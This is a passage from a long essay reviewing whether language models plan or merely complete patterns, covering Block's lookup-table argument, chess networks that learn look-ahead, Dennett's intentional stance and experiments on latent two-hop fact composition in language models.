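In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation without doing anything we would call thinking. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. A judge types a first remark. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with this remark, picks one and types the reply it contains. Each time the judge types again, the machine does the same with conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

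The machine's replies would be as coherent as the programmers could make them. An early reply could even set up a later one, because the programmers wrote whole conversations. But the machine only matches strings. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies show is the programmers' own. He used the example to argue that a capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, which conversation alone cannot establish.

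The same reasoning applies to planning, since a table could hold any set of texts that a planner writes. The example therefore helps the pattern-completion view, but it doesn't show that language models resemble the machine. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, and he accepted that nobody could build it.

### Why a table is not enough

We can put numbers on this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of 20 tokens is

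$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93},$$

or about 10 to the power 94. The observable universe contains something like 10 to the power 80 atoms. A table with a reply to every 20-token prompt is impossible, and so is a table of every 20-token answer.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so this count exaggerates the problem. But even if only ten tokens make sense at each position on average, there are still 10^20 prompts. At two bytes per token, a table storing a 20-token reply to each prompt would take up four billion terabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 0.14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

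Questions about facts are a fairer test, because the same fact can answer many differently worded questions. Suppose there are a million entities, such as people and cities, and a thousand relations, such as "capital of" or "mother of". Pairing each entity with each relation gives a billion one-step queries. Adding a second relation gives a trillion two-step queries. Specifying one of a million entities as the answer takes about 20 bits. The last column below uses Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's 2024 estimate that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

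| Steps | Queries | Storage for the answers | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 2.5 gigabytes | 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 2.5 terabytes | 10 trillion |
| 3 | 1 quadrillion | 2.5 petabytes | 10 quadrillion |

The training data impose a tighter limit. If stating a two-step fact takes 15 tokens, stating all trillion of them once takes 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. Models usually need to be trained on a fact many times before they can recall it. Many of the queries are also meaningless, such as those asking for a river's mother, and people ask only a small part of the rest. A model could well memorise the popular combinations, but not the whole range.

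A model that answers freely chosen two-step questions must therefore use some general rule. The obvious rule is to look up the first fact and then apply the second relation to the result, which would let a model with a billion stored facts answer a trillion questions. But this rule involves no plan in the minimal sense. When the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin within a single forward pass, Texas is an intermediate result that it may never write, and Austin is the next token. The counting argument rules out literal lookup, but it doesn't show whether the model composes facts with or without planning.

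### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also investigate which training texts an answer depends on. They use influence functions, which estimate how much the model's preference for an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. For a document $d$,

$$I(d) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d).$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, and $L(d)$ is the model's loss on the document. The gradients $\nabla$ show how each changes with the parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. Shalizi cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that made the calculation feasible for large models. One of the influential passages in that study comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

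Laura Ruis and colleagues applied the method to factual recall and reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and five million documents from the models' training data. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they ranked the documents by influence.

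Different factual questions drew on mostly different documents. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there. A document that influenced the response to one question about slopes tended to influence responses to others with different numbers, and many of these documents showed how to do such a calculation in a formula or in code.

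This was an early result on simple tasks, and the five million documents were a small part of the models' training data. In a paper presented in 2025, Xinyi Wang, Antonis Antoniades and colleagues found a similar division by another method. They compared the models' outputs with how often matching phrases from question and answer occurred together in the training data. Factual answers followed these frequencies more closely than translation and reasoning did.

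Both findings count against the idea that models only look up stored answers. They fit Shalizi's version of the view quite well, since a worked method for finding slopes is a formula that people hand down. But influence functions trace where an ability came from without showing how the model uses it. A document that taught a model to plan its answer could rank just as high as one that taught it to fill in a template.

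### What the view predicts

If models complete patterns, they should fail when a question combines things in a way that no pattern covers. TIME quotes Bender as saying that anyone who expects a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". Shalizi notes that transformers often learn shortcuts that work very badly on inputs unlike those in training. To test this, researchers have to decide beforehand which inputs count as unlike the training data. Otherwise a defender of the view can explain any result by calling the questions a model answers correctly familiar and the ones it fails new. Kambhampati's group does this by rewriting familiar planning problems with new names.

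If pattern completion is enough, a model should also do better on text that resembles what it saw in training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in a simple cipher. It got 51 per cent right when the decoded sentence was probable and only 13 per cent when it was improbable, although the decoding steps were the same. In a follow-up, o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored much higher but still did better when the answer was probable. The results show that these models did not apply the cipher's rule equally well to every sentence. They are weak evidence about whether the models plan, because a system that plans would also benefit from practice, as people do.

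The view's sharpest prediction is that a later target word plays no causal role in choosing the words before it. Suppressing a representation of "accountant", for example, should not change how likely the model is to write "an". Finding "accountant" in the hidden state would not refute this prediction, since it could be a "breadcrumb", meaning information that helps with the next token and happens to help with later ones too. But when Hanna and Ameisen suppressed such representations, their models became worse at choosing "an", so the strict version of the view is wrong at least for this narrow choice.

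A defender can give up the strict version and still hold that models need no such target for the larger structure of an answer, such as the order of its arguments. This is harder to defend from the training objective alone when models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Shalizi acknowledges that such training aims at a different distribution from the original texts. A reward that depends on the complete answer can favour early words that prepare for later ones. It can also favour openings that have tended to lead to good answers, and a model can learn to write these without representing how the answer will end.

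## The view that planning comes in degrees

On a third view, planning is a matter of degree, and the choice between planning and pattern completion is a false one. Systems differ in how much they work out for the problem at hand and how far ahead they look, and planning has no definite starting point on this scale. For example, a chess player who works through the possible replies is planning, but also relies on patterns to decide which replies are worth considering. Another player may recognise the position and move at once, relying on patterns, after having worked through thousands of similar positions in the past.

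### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which consists of knowledge and practised skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to think through something new. Knowing the multiplication table is crystallized, and proving a new theorem is largely fluid. For an AI system, we can define both in terms of performance. Crystallized intelligence is how well the system does with very little thinking, such as a single forward pass. Fluid intelligence is the improvement that more thinking brings. If $P(c)$ is the system's performance with an amount of computation $c$,

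$$\text{crystallized} = P(c_{\min}), \qquad \text{fluid} = P(c_{\max}) - P(c_{\min}).$$

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, has a network that proposes moves. The strength the program would have if it always played the network's first choice is its crystallized intelligence. The full program also searches. It tries out moves and replies, follows the promising ones further and picks the move that looks best after the search. The strength it gains from searching is its fluid intelligence.

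Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, report figures for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, at chess. The move-proposing network alone had a rating of 1777 in their tournament, and it solved 56 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. With a search of 400 simulations, AlphaZero's rating was 2470 and it solved 96 per cent. By the usual formula for these ratings, the version with search should score

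$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(2470 - 1777)/400}} \approx 0.98$$

points per game against the version without it, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

Training can turn fluid intelligence into crystallized intelligence. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The engine plays against itself using search, and its network then learns to predict how often the search visited each move. After this training, the network's top choice without search can be a move that the engine previously needed search to find.

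For a language model, the crystallized part is roughly what it can do when it answers directly, and the fluid part is what a chain of thought adds. This division differs from the one between pattern completion and planning. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning in the minimal sense, but it does so within one forward pass, so the result counts as crystallized. Written reasoning can also help without any plan, for example by letting the model do a long addition in steps.

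We can also put pattern matching and general reasoning at opposite ends of one scale. Pattern matching uses shallow rules that work only in familiar situations, while general reasoning uses a detailed model of the world that lets a system deal with almost any new problem. A system closer to general reasoning needs fewer rules, because each one applies to more situations.

Researchers could test where a language model lies on this scale by giving it a game in which the usual rules of thumb mislead, such as a chess variant in which controlling the centre is bad. They could also make a model forget a principle and see whether the model can derive it again. A simpler test is to alter a familiar riddle. Earlier models often gave the answer to the original, while newer ones more often account for the change. But such tests mislead people too, and people need time to adjust, so a failure on the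 first attempt doesn't show that a system can't reason.

### Learning the results of search

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, explains how a system can act like a planner without doing any planning when it acts. A direct optimizer works out the best action for the situation it is in. In chess, if $Q(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$ in position $s$, it uses search to estimate

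$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

An amortized optimizer learns from solutions to many earlier problems. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ until its outputs are close to those solutions:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a^*(s_i)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. In a new position the system just computes $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The name comes from accounting, since many later uses share the cost of finding the original solutions.

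Ruoss and colleagues tried this on a large scale. They had Stockfish, a strong engine that searches, evaluate every legal move in every position from ten million human chess games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict the evaluations. The largest network chooses a move by evaluating each legal move and picking the one it rates highest, without exploring what might follow. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

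However, the network sometimes failed to finish games it had almost won. If one move led to checkmate in three and another to checkmate in five, both got the highest score. The network also had no record of which winning strategy it had started, so it could switch between them from move to move until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

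Amortized training makes planning harder to distinguish from pattern completion, because a network that learns to reproduce the results of a search may do so by searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of internal search in Leela's move-proposing network, which keeps a separate hidden state for each square of the board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again.

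The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the hidden state of one square with its hidden state from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the player's second move would land, the network became much less likely to choose the right first move. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, no other square mattered nearly as much. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

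So Leela's network had learned to look ahead within one forward pass. Millidge had thought this possible but expected that a network's fixed number of layers would make powerful search inside it difficult. A model could also search across forward passes, and he describes chain of thought as a very basic form of planning. He notes that people combine both kinds of optimization. They act mostly from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan when the task is new and they have the energy.

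### Treating a system as a planner

If the same training can produce either shortcuts or search, perhaps we should judge a system by what it does. In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume a thing will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take our knight because it knows it would then lose a rook.

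In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs, "whatever its innards". Applied to planning, his criterion would be that a system plans if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well.

This criterion comes in degrees. Dennett sees "no magic moment" between a thermostat, about which the stance predicts very little, and a person. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay applying his ideas to AI, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it is one. Someone who treated the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues as a planner would predict many of its moves correctly, but would wrongly expect it to finish off an opponent in a losing position.

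The main objection is that good predictions do not establish what the internal mechanism is. Block's conversation machine, which looks up replies that people wrote in advance, would pass the test as easily as those people. The intentional stance also cannot distinguish a planner from an improviser with the right probabilities, because both produce the same texts.

Dennett accepts part of this. He considers it beyond doubt that people's behaviour follows a pattern, and treats the claim that a similar pattern inside the brain produces that behaviour as a separate one. He thinks some version of the second claim is probably true, because a brain of limited size could hardly handle so many situations without an efficient system of representation. But he insists that this is a hypothesis that could be false.

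In some puzzles, an observer who saw only Leela's moves would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network hadn't looked ahead. Sandmann and colleagues converted the network's hidden states after each layer directly into preferences among moves. In 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate, the network ranked the winning move first at some intermediate layer but finally chose another. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had devised gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and steering the network away from them made it find the solution in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

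We can therefore use the intentional stance to predict what a system will do, but not to determine whether it plans in the minimal sense.

### A scale of minimal demands

We can make the idea of degrees more precise by asking what minimum abilities a given task requires of a system.

| Demand | Example | Evidence that a system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next fact | Completing "the capital of Texas is" with "Austin" | It gives the right capital for other states too |
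| Keep track of what has been said | Naming the five Great Lakes without repeating one | Changing an earlier name in the list changes which names follow |
| Hold one later target | Choosing a chess move with one's next move in mind | Altering the representation of the later move changes the first |
| Compare several targets | Weighing two lines of play | Altering the representation of a rejected line affects the choice |
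| Revise a plan | Finding another route for a box when the first is blocked | A new plan replaces the old one internally before the system acts on it |

A system can choose the next fact and keep track of what it has said without representing anything that comes later. Planning in the minimal sense begins when a system represents a later target, and the experiments by Jenner and colleagues are good evidence that Leela's network does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network also considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

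Revising a plan is harder to demonstrate. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a built-in planner. They showed that changing the plans in its internal states changed its actions. The agent also did better with extra time to compute, and its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. This suggests that it improves its plans before acting, although an agent could also use the extra time to extend a plan without revising it.

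Systems don't all meet these demands in the same order. The network of Ruoss and colleagues, for example, compares all legal moves but doesn't keep to one line of play. A system can also meet a single demand to different degrees. A target may influence earlier choices strongly or weakly, and on many prompts or few. In larger language models, later words tend to have more influence on earlier choices. Specifying which demands a system meets, and on which tasks, is therefore more informative than giving it one overall degree of planning.

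### What could refute the view

We should call a system a planner only if doing so predicts something that a simpler description misses. Without this condition, the view that planning comes in degrees may seem impossible to refute, since any result shows some degree of planning, even if that degree is zero. Dennett faced a similar problem with the lectern he was speaking from. We could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it won't move, but we could already predict that without giving it beliefs or desires.

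If planning comes in degrees, performance should decline gradually as problems become less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose language models on three sets of 500 chess positions. The first set contained positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. To create the second, the researchers played ten random moves for each side and discarded any positions found in the database. To create the third, they scattered pieces at random. With little or no reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of the common positions, 8.2 per cent of those reached by random moves and 51.6 per cent of those with scattered pieces.

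The decline fits the graded view, but a model that only completes patterns should also get worse as positions become stranger. Three sets are too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop, and Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the random positions may also be harder in themselves. The illegal moves are more informative than the weak ones because the rules are the same in every position.

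The researchers also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before it moved. They measured the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

| Positions | Loss with minimal reasoning | Loss with moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Common | About 52 | 12 |
| Random | About 846 | 299 |

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of the loss in random positions to the loss in common ones rose from about 16 to about 25, and they suggest that reasoning mainly helps the model make better use of what it has memorised. But the difference between the two losses fell from about 795 to 287, and one could equally cite this as evidence of fluid intelligence. A defender of the graded view who can choose between ratios and differences after seeing the results can explain either outcome.

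A sharper test would compare results on individual prompts. Suppose researchers suppress the representation of a later word and measure what share of an earlier word's probability disappears. Two models could both average 60 per cent, one with a share close to 60 per cent on every prompt, and the other with 100 per cent on three prompts out of five and zero on the rest. Only the first model would support the claim that planning itself comes in degrees. The second would either plan or not plan on each prompt, and its average would show how often it planned.

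The results for Leela are uneven in this way but don't settle the matter. When Jenner and colleagues cut a single connection carrying information from the later move's square to the first move's, the effect was large in somewhat more than a tenth of the puzzles and smaller in the others. If tests on language models found a very large effect in 60 per cent of cases and none in the rest, a defender of the view could still say that the models plan to a degree of 60 per cent. But someone who thinks that a model either plans or doesn't in each case would predict the same figure.

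## Does the model work out the linking fact or recall the answer?

A two-hop question is the smallest test of composition, since it takes two facts and one join. If $f$ takes a city to its state and $g$ takes a state to its capital, the question about Dallas asks for

$$g(f(\text{Dallas})) = g(\text{Texas}) = \text{Austin}.$$

Researchers usually tell the model to answer at once, so that any combining of facts has to happen in its hidden states. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may reply "Austin", but this doesn't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had learned that "Austin" is a good answer to questions containing "Dallas" and "capital".

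Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) gave a name to the failures. They asked models of the GPT-3 family for things like the capital of the country where a celebrity was born, and asked for the two underlying facts separately. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{N(\text{both facts and the combined question right})}{N(\text{both facts right})}$$

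The gap persisted up to the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, so a model can store two facts without being able to combine them. But a small gap wouldn't prove that a model combines facts, because some of its right answers may come from shortcuts.

### Two shortcuts

Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could answer correctly without finding the year. Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in training text, and "United States" is also a common guess for any question that asks for a country.

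In a large public corpus, at least one document contained both the celebrity and the answer for 85 per cent of Press's questions, including all 468 about capitals. The Dallas question has the same weakness, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

To exclude the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. To exclude the second shortcut, they removed the subject from each question, asking for example about the year "the person" was born, and dropped the question for any model that still answered correctly. They tested 41 models without letting them write out their reasoning, and counted only cases in which the model knew both facts.

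| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. The bridge entity is a year in about 96 per cent of them and a country in only 166 questions. It would be misleading to say that these models compose either 8 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues suspect that training texts present facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years.

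When GPT-4o could reason in writing first, it answered 92.8 per cent of the questions. GPT-4o apparently had a general rule for combining facts, but for most of these questions it could apply it only by writing down the bridge entity. (These are models of 2024, so the scores are no guide to what current ones can do.)

Without the precautions against shortcuts, the models' measured ability to compose was about three times as high. Even with them, nobody outside the companies can check what the commercial models were trained on. OLMo 7B can be checked because its developers published its training data. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts and didn't seem to be guessing. At some point in its training, it answered 13 of them correctly, although the subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 12 of these cases, it had learned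 both facts first. The successes are few, but recall of the answer can hardly explain them.

### Invented facts

Another way to exclude recall is to teach a model facts that nobody has written about. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing." They used these facts to fine-tune four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o), which means they continued training the finished models on new text.

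The training text gave each separate fact as a question and answer in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the sets, it also included the combined question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 sets, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test.

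All four models learned the separate facts, and they did well when they could first write down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability each model gave the right city. It was about the same as for a city from another test question, so these two models hadn't learned even a slight preference for the right answer.

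The order in which the network stores the facts is one possible cause. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so if a model finds Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds the spouse too late to look up the city. But if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the layers up to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but Llama still failed. They also added a loss term that pushed the hidden state in layer 10 towards the spouse's name. Llama learned to represent the spouse for the training questions but not for the test questions.

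Llama did better under easier conditions:

| Facts | Where the model met them | Combined questions, answered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented | In separate training documents | At chance |
| Both invented | In the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented | In the prompt, among facts about ten other couples | Above chance |
| One invented, one real | Invented fact in fine-tuning, real fact in original training | About 20% right |

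A model that succeeds when both facts appear in the same training document may still be recalling the answer, since it may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights and can attend to both facts at once.

The best evidence of composition comes from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things. One set gave people favourite programming languages. After learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite is Scala, the model might be asked who created her favourite language. Averaged over 63 kinds of question, Llama correctly answered more than 99 per cent of questions about the invented facts, about 65 per cent of those about the real facts, and roughly 20 per cent of the combined questions. If all the correct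 combined answers came from cases where it had both facts right, it combined them in about 31 per cent (0.20/0.65) of those cases.

No training text can have linked Nadia with Martin Odersky, who created Scala, because she doesn't exist and the fine-tuning text mentioned only the language. Llama also can't have just guessed common answers. It gave the right answers much higher probability than the same answers shuffled among the questions, and a guess that ignores the person would do about equally well on both. One small reason for caution is that some names may have made the country easier to guess, though they could hardly have helped with a programming language. Virtanen, for example, is a common Finnish surname, and one of the researchers' examples of an invented fact is that Nadia was born in Finland.

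Balesni and colleagues showed that Llama can compose two facts that it learned separately. They didn't show how it does this, or how often models answer ordinary questions this way. It also isn't clear why having one real fact makes such a difference. The researchers suspect that failures come from a mismatch between two forms of the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce Hay as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to use Hay as an input. To answer a combined question, it has to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and the two may look different inside the network. This alone doesn't explain why Scala could serve as both output and input. But in all of the pairs with one real fact, the invented fact came first and the real one second, and later experiments suggest that this order matters.

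### Practice at combining

Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning may differ from those it learns in its original training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthday and employer, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask when someone's friend was born. When the original training text contained no combined facts, a model of GPT-2's design got 97 per cent of single facts right but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions.

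The researchers then divided the people into two groups and added combined facts about the first group to the training text. In the best of eight versions, the model correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about people in the first group whom the later fine-tuning had left out. For the second group, it correctly answered only 1 or 2 per cent in every version.

In some versions the model also knew fewer single facts about the second group, only 37 per cent in the worst case, and this could explain part of the failure. It can't explain all of it. In a model of Llama's design, one version gave the following results:

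| People | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined facts in the training text | 98% | 77% |
| Only single facts in the training text | 99% | 1% |

A general rule for combining facts would work for anyone whose facts the model knows. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations specific to the people it mentions. Some of the successes may be recall, because the added text contained combined facts about the first group. Combined facts that named the friend didn't help by themselves. The model needed text that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did. It also failed on three-hop questions about either group.

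Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a model's success on new two-hop questions depends on training with the second fact in other two-hop questions. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 abstract entities. The two-hop questions in the training text used 95 per cent of these facts, and the other 5 per cent appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95 per cent. Late in training, it also improved on questions where only the second fact came from that set. When the second fact came from the 5 per cent, it stayed near chance, regardless of which set the first fact came from.

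This could explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. When the first fact was invented and the second was real, such as who created Scala, Llama's training data probably included many sentences that used this kind of knowledge without naming the subject, as in "the creator of the language". When both facts were invented, the training data had no such sentences for the second. The high scores for countries in the study by Yang and colleagues may have a similar explanation. But these comparisons involve very different models, and nobody can count how often a commercial model was trained to use a particular fact.

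### From the bridge entity to the answer

Zhang and colleagues also examined how their network reaches correct answers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get the probabilities the model would assign if it stopped there. Each question consisted of an entity and two relations, like "Dallas, state, capital". The bridge entity became readable at the position of the first relation by layer 5. In later layers, the answer grew stronger at the position of the second relation. So the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact.

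Activation patching supported this account. The researchers replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity with one from a different fact leading to the same entity, such as "Texas" from a prompt about Houston in our example. Once the network could answer new questions, it usually still answered correctly after this replacement, but its accuracy fell when they used random noise instead. The upper layers therefore rely on the bridge entity and can use it regardless of which fact it came from.

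When the network recalls a single fact, the answer is already present by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. If a fact appears in training only on its own, the upper layers are therefore never trained to look it up from a bridge entity. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on such facts in the form of hidden states, the network improved substantially on the questions it had failed.

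A looped transformer, which runs the hidden states through the same layers twice, solved much of the problem without the extra training. Its second pass reuses the layers that learned to look up facts from words. It answered 84 per cent of questions in which neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training question, and 66 per cent on sentences built from real facts in the Wikidata database.

In Anthropic's Dallas experiment, replacing the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer to "Sacramento". This suggests that a large commercial model can use a similar route, since changing the state would have made no difference if Claude had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin. But Balesni and colleagues note that the Anthropic study also found shortcut circuits alongside the two-hop ones. The replacement shows that the representation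 of the state can determine the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes.

Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) found that in many of the questions that models got wrong, the bridge entity was present in the hidden states, but the later layers didn't use it. They called this "hopping too late". For example, a model might identify Texas only after the layers that could supply the capital have already run. Copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones gave the model a second attempt, which corrected some of the errors. A looped transformer gets a second attempt on every question. But timing can't be the only problem, because Llama failed to combine two invented facts even when Balesni and colleagues stored them in the right order.

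The form in which the bridge entity reaches the second lookup also matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small networks on two separate worlds of 500 invented entities each. The networks learned all the individual facts about both worlds, but two-hop sentences about only one. On two-hop questions about the other world, neither an ordinary transformer nor a plain looped one got more than 1.2 per cent right. The plain looped design did much better in the work by Zhang and colleagues, which used about seven two-hop questions for each individual fact. Zhang and Chen used two, and doubling that ratio didn't help.

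Their own design, called Baton, also goes through the layers twice. Between the two passes, it converts its prediction of the bridge entity into that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a written word as it enters the network. The second pass can then process "Texas" as if it were in the text. When the researchers trained Baton to predict only the answers, two of its three versions became almost perfect on the unpractised world and stayed that way. When they changed one of these versions to pass on the bridge entity as an ordinary hidden state, the first pass still found the right entity for 99.9 per cent of the questions, but the network answered no more than about 3 per cent of them correctly.

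So a network can store both facts, find the bridge entity in time and still be unable to use it. This probably helps explain why written reasoning works so well. When a model writes "Texas", the bridge entity takes the same form it had when the model learned the second fact.

Baton became much less reliable, however, when it was trained to predict every token, as language models are. On average, its best version rose to 78 per cent on the unpractised world, then fell to 49 per cent by the end of training. Another version, which had been almost perfect before, now never got above 1 per cent. Zhang and Chen attribute this second failure to what the network has to predict in the middle of a sentence. In "Ann's mother's birthplace is Rome", for example, the word after "Ann's mother's" is "birthplace", so training pushes the network to predict "birthplace" at the point where this version should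 be working out who the mother is. The best version finds the mother using a separate set of hidden states, which don't have to predict the next word.

The decline in the best version is harder to explain. At the end, the network could still recall all the single facts, and in most runs it still found the right bridge entity for at least 86 per cent of the questions. Giving it the correct entity raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points at most, so it had lost much of its ability to do the second lookup. Removing random variation from the training targets delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. These networks have only about 3.4 million parameters and learned a single sentence pattern, so we can't assume that large models lose the ability in the same way. But a network that learns to compose when trained on answers alone may not do so under ordinary language-model training.

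### Answers without a visible bridge

Models don't always seem to go through a bridge entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested Llama 3 3B by giving it ten example input-output pairs followed by a new input. In one task, the output was the Spanish translation of the input's opposite, so "bogus" led to "auténtico" by way of "authentic". In another, the input was a film and the output was its director's birth year. The paper examined cases in which the model could do each step separately and gave the right final answer.

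In the Spanish task, the logit lens showed the English opposite before the Spanish word, but in the film task it showed no sign of the director. Across all tasks, 82 per cent of the examples had either a very weak or a strong trace of the intermediate answer. This suggests that the model uses one of two methods for most questions. Both can lead to correct answers, since accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how strongly the intermediate answer appeared.

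Which method the model uses seems to depend on how it represents the inputs and outputs. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector $v$ to the embedding of any input gives roughly the vector of its answer:

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + v$$

Here $e_x$ is the embedding of the input and $u_{g(f(x))}$ is the row of the output matrix $W_U$ that scores the answer. Tasks that this equation fitted better showed weaker traces of the intermediate answer, and the fit accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in trace strength between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick think the model treats such combinations as single relations. If so, it can get from a film to its director's year of birth as directly as from a country to its capital.

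We can't be sure that the director is absent from the hidden states, because the logit lens detects only information in the form that the output step uses, and the researchers identified each name by its first token. But a second method of reading the hidden states gave similar results, and so did activation patching. In the Spanish task, the researchers replaced the hidden state that carried the English opposite with one from a prompt about a different word. The original answer became much less likely, and the Spanish opposite of the other word became more likely. Patching had a weaker effect in examples without a visible intermediate answer.

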